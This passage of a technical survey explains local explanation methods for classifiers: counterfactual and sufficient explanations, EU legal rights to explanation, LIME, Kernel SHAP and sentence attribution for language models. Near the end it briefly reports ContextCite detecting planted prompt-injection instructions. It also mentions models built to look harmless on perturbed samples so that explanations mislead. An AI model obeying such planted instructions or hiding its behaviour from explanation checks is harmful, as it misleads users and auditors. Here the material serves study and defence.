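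For linear classifiers with two classes, Martens and Provost prove that no explanation is shorter than the first one the algorithm finds. The algorithm removes words in order of their contribution to the score, largest first, until the label changes after k words. Removing any smaller set lowers the score by at most the sum of the k − 1 largest contributions, which was not enough to change the label.

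This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear classifiers. If two words are redundant, removing either one may leave the score unchanged, so the algorithm postpones both, even if the pair is the shortest explanation. Martens and Provost tried to shorten their results by replacing several words with fewer others. This saved a word in less than 1% of explanations and took up to two hours for each, so they left it out. The paper that introduced LIME later used a greedy version of the removal method for comparison.

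### Blocked web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a company that screens pages for advertisers. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. They trained two support vector machines, one linear and one nonlinear, on 90% of the pages and allowed at most 30 words in an explanation:

| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 96.2% | 93.3% |
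| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear machine took longer mainly because each run of the classifier was slower. Most pages without an explanation contained so much evidence of adult content that removing 30 words was not enough to reverse the decision. For the linear machine, SEDC explained 90.3% of the wrongly blocked pages, using an average of 9.2 words, and 76.0% of the correctly blocked pages, using an average of 15.3. This difference is useful because complaints are more likely to concern wrongly blocked pages.

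Global explanations did much worse. A decision tree with 327 nodes agreed with the classifier on only 87% of pages. Martens and Provost also found that a reader would need more than 2,000 of the words with the largest weights to find an explanation for even half of 100 blocked pages. The number was so high because different pages were blocked for very different words, some of them in other languages.

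Some explanations revealed errors. One harmless page was blocked because of the words "searches" and "airline". Removing seven words, including "investments" and "fund", made another page acceptable. The most similar training page, which shared 44 of its 57 words, was labeled "adult", so the error may have come from the training data. In other cases, the words strongly suggested that the classifier was right and the human label was wrong.

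An explanation from SEDC is always correct in the narrow sense that removing its words changes the label, because the algorithm has run the classifier without them. The experiment therefore measures how short the explanations are and how long they take to find, but not whether people understand them, which Martens and Provost acknowledge they did not study rigorously. A list of 15 words is short compared with the vocabulary, but it can still be hard to see why those words matter together.

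### Changing values instead of removing words

A loan applicant can't remove her income, but it could have been higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extend the idea to such features. Given an instance x and a desired output y′, they search for a nearby instance x′ that gets this output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

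The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes distance from the original instance. In practice, the method solves the problem for a fixed λ and then increases λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Dividing by it means that a change adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely among people.

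The applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 5 on the bank's formula, 2x₁ − 3x₂, and needs 6 for a loan. She could reach 6 by earning $5,000 more or owing $3,333 less. If the median absolute deviation is $15,000 for income and $5,000 for debts, the first change has a distance of 0.33 and the second 0.67. The income change is smaller, so the explanation is that she would have received the loan with an income of $45,000. With λ = 1, the search stops at an income of $44,167, which scores 5.83. With λ = 10, it stops at $44,917, which scores 5.98.

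Adding up absolute differences favours explanations that change few features. If the bank instead minimized the sum of squared dollar differences, the applicant would have to earn $1,538 more and owe $2,308 less. With many features, squared distances tend to produce long lists of small changes.

Wachter and colleagues compare distance measures using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. With unweighted squared distances, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, took values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the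 student's real data. With the weighted absolute distance, a black student who had scored 28.0 on the exam would have received an average prediction if she had scored 33.5 and been white.

In the example, the explanations for both black students change their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. The same network made the predictions for the three white students, but their explanations leave race unchanged. As Wachter and colleagues point out, an explanation that leaves race out therefore does not show that race had no influence.

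### Plausible and feasible changes

The nearest instance with a different label can be useless. In image classifiers, the same kind of search finds adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to see that nevertheless receive another label. Wachter and colleagues already mention that the best explanation may depend on which features a person can change and how likely a change is in reality, but they leave these considerations out of their formula. Later researchers added them as constraints:

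$$\min_{x'}\,d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y',\quad x'\in A(x),\quad p(x')\geq\varepsilon$$

Here A(x) is the set of instances that this person could reach, and p(x′) is an estimate of how common instances like x′ are. The first added constraint, feasibility, rules out changes such as becoming younger. The second, plausibility, rules out values such as a grade average of 8.4. In 2019, Berk Ustun and colleagues used integer programming to find feasible changes for linear classifiers. In 2020, Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed looking for a path to the new instance through regions where real cases are common.

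Even a feasible change may have side effects. If the applicant changes jobs to earn $45,000, her years in the current job fall to zero, and a classifier that uses this feature may reject her again. In 2021, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed searching for actions and using a causal model to calculate their consequences. Wachter and colleagues had chosen not to use causal models, which are difficult to build and unnecessary for someone who only wants to check her records for errors. But an applicant who wants advice needs to know what else will change. The advice also depends on the bank using the same classifier when she applies again.

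Feasibility constraints can hide information someone needs to contest a decision. If a program treats race as unchangeable, a black student would learn only that she needs a higher exam score, not that her race affected the prediction. Explanations for contesting a decision should therefore allow race to vary, even though explanations meant as advice should not.

### Values that are enough to fix the decision

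Sufficient explanations, which Huang and Marques-Silva use in their criticism of Shapley values, are a counterpart to counterfactual explanations. They are the smallest sets of feature values that fix the decision whatever the other values are. For the page with three words, the first and second words suffice because the score is at least 0.4 with or without the third. The first and third also suffice, with a score of at least 0.2. The first alone does not, because the page would score −0.2 without the other two.

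Requiring the decision to hold for every possible input can make explanations long. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relax this requirement. An anchor is a rule A that the instance satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same label:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)\bigr)\geq\tau$$

where z is a random variation of the instance and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The algorithm builds rules step by step, samples variations that satisfy them and runs the classifier on each. It guarantees only with high probability that the precision is above τ, because it estimates precision from samples. Among the rules that pass, it prefers those with high coverage, meaning those that apply to many instances.

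If the other two words each appear in half of the variations, the rule "contains the first word" has a precision of 0.75, because the page is allowed only when both are missing. With a threshold of 0.95, the anchor needs a second word. But if the other words each appear in 90% of the variations, the precision rises to 0.99 and the first word is enough. An anchor therefore depends on both the classifier and how the program generates variations.

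In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new instances more precisely and with less effort using anchors than using linear explanations. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the method needs extensive sampling, must divide continuous features into ranges, and may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

### Exact answers by logical reasoning

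Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) keep the strict requirement in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They convert naive Bayes and some related classifiers into decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees but merge identical branches, and use the diagrams to find minimal sets of features whose values suffice for the classification. The conversion can require a lot of computation because the diagram may grow exponentially with the number of features.

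In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) instead write the classifier as a set of logical or numerical constraints and analyze it with a solver. A simple procedure starts with all features fixed at their values and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses the solver to check whether any values of the free features could change the label. If so, it fixes the feature again; otherwise, it leaves the feature free. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient explanation.

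For the three words, freeing the first could lower the score to −0.2, so it stays fixed. Freeing the second keeps the score at 0.2 or higher, so it can remain free. Freeing the third as well could lower the score to −0.2, so it stays fixed, and the result is the first and third words. If the procedure had considered the third word before the second, it would have returned the first and second. It guarantees that no feature in the result is unnecessary, but not that the result is the shortest.

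### How the two kinds of explanation are related

Counterfactual and sufficient explanations of the same decision determine each other. In the example, the sets are:

| Counterfactual explanations | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| First word | First and second words |
| Second and third words | First and third words |

Each set on the right contains at least one word from every set on the left, and no smaller set does. The same holds in the other direction. Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this always holds when a counterfactual explanation is defined as a minimal set of features for which some other values would change the label.

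A set of fixed features is sufficient for a label exactly when it contains at least one feature from every counterfactual explanation. If it contained none of the features in some explanation, those features would be free to change, and changing them would change the label, so the set would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a fixed set is not sufficient, some change to the other features alters the label, and those features must include a counterfactual explanation that shares no features with the fixed set.

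The difference between sufficient and counterfactual explanations matters to an applicant whose low income and high debts are each enough for a refusal. Each fact is a sufficient explanation, but the only counterfactual explanation is that she would have been approved if both had been different. If the bank told her only that her income was too low, the reason would be true, but she could raise her income and be refused again because of her debts.

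### The cost of exact explanations

For linear classifiers, both kinds are easy to compute. To find the shortest counterfactual explanation of the blocked page, one removes the largest contributions until their total reaches the score of 0.8. To find the shortest sufficient explanation, one lets the features with the smallest contributions vary, as long as the score is guaranteed to stay positive. The third word can vary because it can lower the score by only 0.4, but letting the second vary too could lower it by 1.0. Sorting the features takes most of the time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives such an algorithm, which also covers naive Bayes, where the earlier method could take exponential time and memory.

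Neural networks are much harder to explain exactly. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that, for networks with yes-or-no inputs, finding the smallest set of changes that reverses a decision is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still, because it involves checking all values of the free features for each candidate set. The procedure that frees one feature at a time avoids the search for the smallest set, but for a photograph with 150,528 input values it would still need that many difficult solver calls.

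In 2025, Shahaf Bassan and colleagues made the questions easier by replacing the network with a much smaller one, built so that any explanation sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network gives no satisfactory explanation, they enlarge it step by step. Programs for image networks also commonly limit how much each free pixel can change. The resulting guarantee is exact but covers only images close to the original, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if part of the picture were replaced.

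### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly in response to a legal dispute. They argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. They recommended that companies give counterfactual explanations anyway, because they can help people understand and contest decisions without revealing how the classifier works.

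The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing too low. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

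The Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This closely matches a counterfactual explanation, but the Court does not require it. One counterfactual would probably not be enough, because it can leave out data that influenced the decision, as the white students' explanations left out race. Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because it would not be concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

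Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, titled *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a separate right. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article also applies when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

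The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not postpone Article 86. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not already in force and not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. However, the amendments (*AI Act Documents*) postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. They also exempt high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 too. For now, a bank would then owe no explanation under the AI Act for decisions made with its existing credit classifier, and a refused applicant would have to rely on the GDPR.

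## Fitting a simple model around one instance

Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees each imitated a whole neural network, which made them less reliable for explaining single decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which fits a new surrogate model for every instance. The surrogate has to agree with the classifier only on inputs similar to that instance, so it can be very simple, for example a weighted sum of ten words.

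### Presence features and nearby samples

The features a classifier uses may mean nothing to a reader. Many text classifiers, for instance, turn each word into a long list of numbers. LIME therefore also represents the instance x as a list x′ of ones and zeros. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For a photograph, each entry records whether a super-pixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, is left unchanged or turned grey.

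LIME sets random entries of x′ to zero to get a sample z′, builds the matching text or image z, and runs the classifier f on it. It then fits a surrogate g to these outputs:

$$\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The sum measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier. Samples close to x count most, and the width σ determines how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance D from x. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use weighted sums as surrogates and allow at most K non-zero weights, so a user has to look at no more than K words or patches.

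Trying every set of K features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues run a Lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of its weights and so sets many of them to zero. They relax the penalty until K features have non-zero weights. They then fit an ordinary least-squares regression on those K features to get final weights without the shrinkage that the Lasso causes. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

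### A review of three words

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Not bad, funny" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and a user wants an explanation with two words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default settings of the software for text. LIME draws the number of words to remove, from one to all of them, and then draws which words to remove. If t is the share of words missing, the sample gets the weight

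$$\pi=e^{-8\left(1-\sqrt{1-t}\right)^2}$$

With three words, there are seven possible samples:

| Words left | Probability of "positive" | Chance of being drawn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.7 | 1/9 | 0.764 |
| not, funny | 0.6 | 1/9 | 0.764 |
| bad, funny | 0.4 | 1/9 | 0.764 |
| not | 0.4 | 1/9 | 0.240 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.240 |
| funny | 0.8 | 1/9 | 0.240 |
| none | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.0003 |

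As the penalty falls, the Lasso selects "not" and then "funny". With many samples, the least-squares step gives

$$g(z')=0.337+0.235\,z'_{\text{not}}+0.102\,z'_{\text{funny}}$$

The user sees only the two weights and can't tell from them how well the surrogate fits. For the complete review, the surrogate predicts 0.674 instead of 0.9, because the objective doesn't require an exact match at the instance. The surrogate also accounts for only a third of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs. The word "bad" raises the probability by 0.3 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when it isn't, and no weighted sum of single words can express this. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate such a measure of fit from its own samples and show it to the user.

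### Recovering features that are known to matter

To test whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 product reviews, once for books and once for DVDs. They restricted these classifiers to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each prediction used. LIME then named up to ten words for each of 400 other reviews. It found more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used, for both kinds of classifier and both kinds of product.

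For comparison, they tried random choice, gradients of Baehrens and colleagues' Parzen imitation, and a greedy procedure that repeatedly removes the most influential word, much like Martens and Provost's. The Parzen gradients found far fewer of the words, probably because a single imitation has to cover a classifier with thousands of features. The greedy procedure did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on trees, where removing one word often changes nothing. The test is convincing because the answers come from the classifier and not from the subject matter, but it only checks which words appear in an explanation, not whether their weights are right.

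A second test simulated users who distrust a quarter of all features. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and LIME's explanations led users to the right judgement most reliably. But the users followed different rules for different methods. With LIME or Parzen, they recalculated the prediction without the distrusted words. With greedy or random explanations, they rejected any prediction whose explanation contained even one such word. Ten random words will include at least one distrusted word about 94% of the time, so those users would reject almost everything. Much of LIME's advantage over these two methods therefore comes from providing weights, and less from choosing better words.

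### The word "Posting"

LIME's best-known result comes from the 20 newsgroups data, a collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation for one message consisted mostly of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

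The test messages came from the same collection, so the problem could not show up in the accuracy figure. To measure it, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of these pages. A second classifier, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroups (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The web page results independently confirm what the explanation suggested, as removing the copyright tag did for the horse classifier.

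### Choosing which explanations to read

A single explanation reveals a flaw only if the user happens to look at the right instance. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose a way of choosing a few instances whose explanations together cover the important features, which they call submodular pick. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of instance i. The importance of a feature and the coverage of a set of instances V are

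$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},\qquad c(V)=\sum_{j:\ W_{ij}>0\ \text{for some}\ i\in V} I_j$$

so coverage is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard. The greedy algorithm starts with no instances and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most.

For example, suppose four messages have explanations in which every listed word has a weight of 1:

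| Message | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host | 3.15 | – |
| B | Posting, God | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| C | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| D | Bible, faith | 2.00 | 2.00 |

"Posting" appears three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Host" has an importance of √2, and every other word has an importance of 1. A user who has time for two explanations gets A and D. Message C would be as good a first choice as A, but it adds nothing once A has been chosen.

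Coverage is submodular, meaning each instance adds less as the set grows. The greedy algorithm therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. But coverage ignores the sign and size of a weight. If a word counts for atheism in one message and for Christianity in another, either message is enough to cover it, so the user may never see the contradiction. Ribeiro and colleagues also left the method for images open, because patches of different photographs are hard to match.

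### People who judge a classifier by its explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two religion classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They compared the classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing messages had 100 workers. Workers were good at finding the better classifier with every combination, including those with greedy explanations, but LIME with submodular pick gave the best results. The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy on the newsgroups.

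In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people each saw explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people examined each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 more, and another five people examined each of those. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that this second data set existed. Each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and removed 200 words on average when submodular pick selected the messages, compared with 157 when they were chosen at random.

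For the husky and wolf test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognize snow. They showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, ten of its predictions. Eight were right. The classifier had taken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students answered questions before and after they saw the explanations, which highlighted the snow:

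| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Every student also saw an untrustworthy classifier, so anything that made them more suspicious counted as a success. Suermondt and Cooper's test of INSITE, which used only correct diagnoses, had the opposite bias. Neither design can show whether explanations help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

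### Weights that return Shapley values

LIME's choice of distance and width is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice turns the same regression into a method for computing Shapley values, which they call Kernel SHAP. The surrogate must be a weighted sum with a constant, the complexity penalty must be zero, and a sample with s of the M features present must get the weight

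$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

When s = 0 or s = M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly when all features are missing and when all are present.

The review with three words can serve as a check, with the empty text as the baseline. The infinite weights fix the constant at 0.5 and make the three word weights add up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The other six samples all get the weight 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, so they count equally. If φ is the weight of "not", the sample that contains only "not" has an error of 0.4 − 0.5 − φ. The sample that lacks only "not" should score 0.9 − φ, but the classifier gives it 0.4. The two squared errors are therefore

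$$(\varphi+0.1)^2+(\varphi-0.5)^2$$

and their sum is smallest halfway between −0.1 and 0.5, at 0.20. The same calculation gives −0.05 for "bad" and 0.25 for "funny". These three numbers add up to 0.4, as they must. (If they did not, the regression would shift all three by the same amount.) Averaging over the six orders in which the words can arrive gives the same values. In these orders, "not" adds −0.1 twice, 0.6 once, −0.2 once and 0.5 twice, which makes 1.2 in total, or 0.20 on average.

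LIME gives different answers for the same review, even when it may use all three words:

| | LIME, default width | LIME, all samples weighted equally | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| bad | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| funny | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Surrogate's output for the full review | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the classifier than the earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy, because it estimates all the values together in one regression. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, treats Kernel SHAP as a special case of LIME.

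Kernel SHAP is hardly local in LIME's sense. With ten features, a sample that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a sample that drops only one, and 70 times the weight of a sample that keeps five. This weighting is better suited to dividing the whole difference between the baseline and the prediction among the features than to showing how the classifier treats reviews similar to the one being explained.

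### Different explanations from different runs

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same instance can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the instances into six groups, and within each group three of the features determined the class. They ran LIME 100 times on each of several instances to explain a random forest trained on these data, and different runs often selected different features. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the groups rather than those that matter within them. In one such group, LIME identified the right three features when the samples were drawn from a region a tenth as wide.

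Both kinds of answer can be correct, since only a larger change moves an instance into another group. Zhang and colleagues also judged the explanations against the rule that generated the data, which the forest may not have learned perfectly. Their clearest evidence is the variation between runs, which can be measured without knowing the correct answer.

LIME's explanations don't always vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They had no access to it, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels. For two defendants, 50 runs of LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. This stability only shows that LIME drew enough samples, although Zhang and colleagues consider the explanations trustworthy. The forest might use race where COMPAS itself uses something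 that correlates with race.

For images, Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that two runs on the same photograph disagreed even with 16,384 samples each. Of the patches selected in at least one run, fewer than 40% were selected in both. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the sample weights. In their version of LIME, the squared distance is the number of missing patches and σ is 0.25, so a sample with one missing patch gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. In a photograph with 20 patches, only about two random samples in 100,000 lack at most one patch, so a run of 16,384 will usually contain none. The software's penalty on large coefficients then outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients close to zero, where small random differences determine their order.

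Their remedy is to draw samples near the instance instead of drawing them everywhere and ignoring most of them. The weights also depend on the distance measure. With the cosine distance from the text example and the same nominal width of 0.25, a sample with half of its words missing still gets a weight of 0.50. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments with the default settings for text, 100 runs on a restaurant review with 35 different words gave coefficients close to their theoretical values. Users can check for instability by running LIME several times, but a stable result can still depend on the width.

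### The width of the neighbourhood

For the three-word review, the default width gives "bad" a small positive weight, while an extremely wide neighbourhood gives it a clearly negative one. Neither weight is an error, because "bad" usually has "not" beside it close to the original text and often appears without it further away. Mardaoui and Garreau show the same reversal for the word "came" in a real review, which counts against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

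Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, show that the width can even make an important feature disappear from the explanation. They analyse LIME for tables of numbers, where the software divides each feature into four ranges with equally many cases. The presence feature then records whether a sample lies in the same range as the instance. They prove that, for a linear classifier, each surrogate coefficient is proportional to the classifier's slope for that feature, so features the classifier ignores get zero, but the factor differs between features. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, although both features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished.

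The division into ranges causes this. Suppose a bank's score rises steadily with income, and an applicant earns $40,000, in the range from $30,000 to $50,000. If samples inside the range average $40,000, and those outside are half at $20,000 and half at $60,000 with equal weights, both groups have the same average income and therefore the same average score. Being in the range then appears to make no difference. At another width, the poorer and richer samples would have different weights and the effect would reappear.

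According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model exactly, given enough samples, if it does not divide the features into ranges. This answers the objection for linear models, but without ranges, LIME cannot give explanations such as "income between $30,000 and $50,000", which many people find easier to read than a slope. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to a version closer to the software's defaults and uses it to explain odd results LIME produces for decision trees.

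For models that are not linear, choosing the width also means trading stability against fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider neighbourhood makes the explanation more stable, because the samples vary more, but makes a straight line fit the classifier less well. Tuning the width can balance the two, but it cannot determine how large a change the user cares about. When a sign reverses between two reasonable widths, as it does for "bad", showing both results gives the user more information than showing only one.

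### Behaviour that presence features miss

If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", turning patches grey cannot reveal that it relies on the colour, because the colour is spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give this example and accept that any choice of presence features will miss something. A user who suspects the colour could add a feature that switches it to normal, but LIME would not generate that feature itself. For texts, the presence features cover only words that the text contains, so an explanation can't mention a word whose absence was decisive.

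The samples can also be very different from the classifier's training data. Tan and colleagues treated images as lists of pixel values and found that the distance between photographs and their LIME samples was about 0.7 times the length of the original image. We would expect this distance if half of the image turned black, since √½ is about 0.71. The explanation also depends on what replaces the hidden patches. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch, which depend on the baseline in the same way. More seriously, models built to behave harmlessly on artificial samples can make any explanation based on perturbed inputs misleading.

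One response is to fit the local surrogate to real cases. MAPLE, a related method described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, uses training examples and weights them with an ensemble of decision trees. However, it has little data to fit when few training examples are similar to the instance.

For text, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, fill the gaps instead of leaving them. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", and a classifier trained on normal sentences may react to it unpredictably. Their method keeps the words that are present in a sample exactly as they were and has a language model write new words for the missing ones. In half of the 20 samples, the new words should preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half they should change it. Mihaila and colleagues compared the explanations of BERT classifiers with the words that human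 annotators had marked as important, using 50 sentences from each of three tasks. In the results, 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is what a random ranking would achieve:

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Faulty grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME scored 0.255 on the grammar task, whereas it would score about 0.5 without any signal. It therefore consistently ranked the annotators' words low, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, the best result in that column. This contradicts Mihaila and colleagues' conclusion that broken sentences give LIME no signal. The low score could be due to the sign convention or to how deletion affects a faulty sentence, but the comparison does not show which.

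Agreement with annotators also differs from faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on words that people consider unimportant. LIME-LLM has an advantage in agreement with annotators because it preferentially replaces words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. Human-like expectations about which words are important therefore enter the samples before the classifier is run. The objection to broken sentences still holds, but these results are weak evidence that fluent replacements describe the classifier better.

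### Sentences as features for language models

A language model that answers questions from documents raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Its input can contain thousands of words, and its output is text rather than a class. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as the features when it adapts LIME for comparison, because removing fragments of words corrupts the syntax and produces noisy results.

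Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) had already used this approach in *ContextCite* to find which sentences of the supplied documents led a model to make a statement. Their method removes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability that the model would still generate the original statement. It converts this probability into log odds, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit. After repeating this for many random subsets, it fits a Lasso and uses its coefficients as the sentences' scores. Unlike LIME, it weights all samples equally.

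In one example, 32 samples were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while leaving out each sentence in turn would take 98 runs. An ordinary regression could not find a unique solution for 98 weights from 32 samples, but the Lasso can succeed because usually only a few sentences matter to a statement. The surrogate also handles redundancy better than leaving out one sentence at a time. If two sentences contain the same fact, and including either or both adds *a* to the log odds, leaving out just one changes nothing. Over all four combinations, the average increase in log odds is *a* when the first sentence is present and *a*/2 when it is missing, so the surrogate gives each sentence a weight of *a*/2.

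Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, with two language models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. Even with 32 samples, their method matched or outperformed scores based on gradients, attention weights or leaving out one sentence at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other. These tests measure faithfulness directly, but only for the kind of change the surrogate was trained on.

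The scores identify sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, so a reader can notice the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested prompt injection by planting instructions in documents to manipulate the model's answer. The planted text received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

*AttriBoT* (2024) instead reduces the computation needed to leave out single sentences, for example by first using a smaller model to discard unpromising ones. None of the existing methods it tested was both faster and more accurate. But it measures accuracy by agreement with exact leave-one-out differences, so a method with a perfect score would still miss a fact that appears twice.

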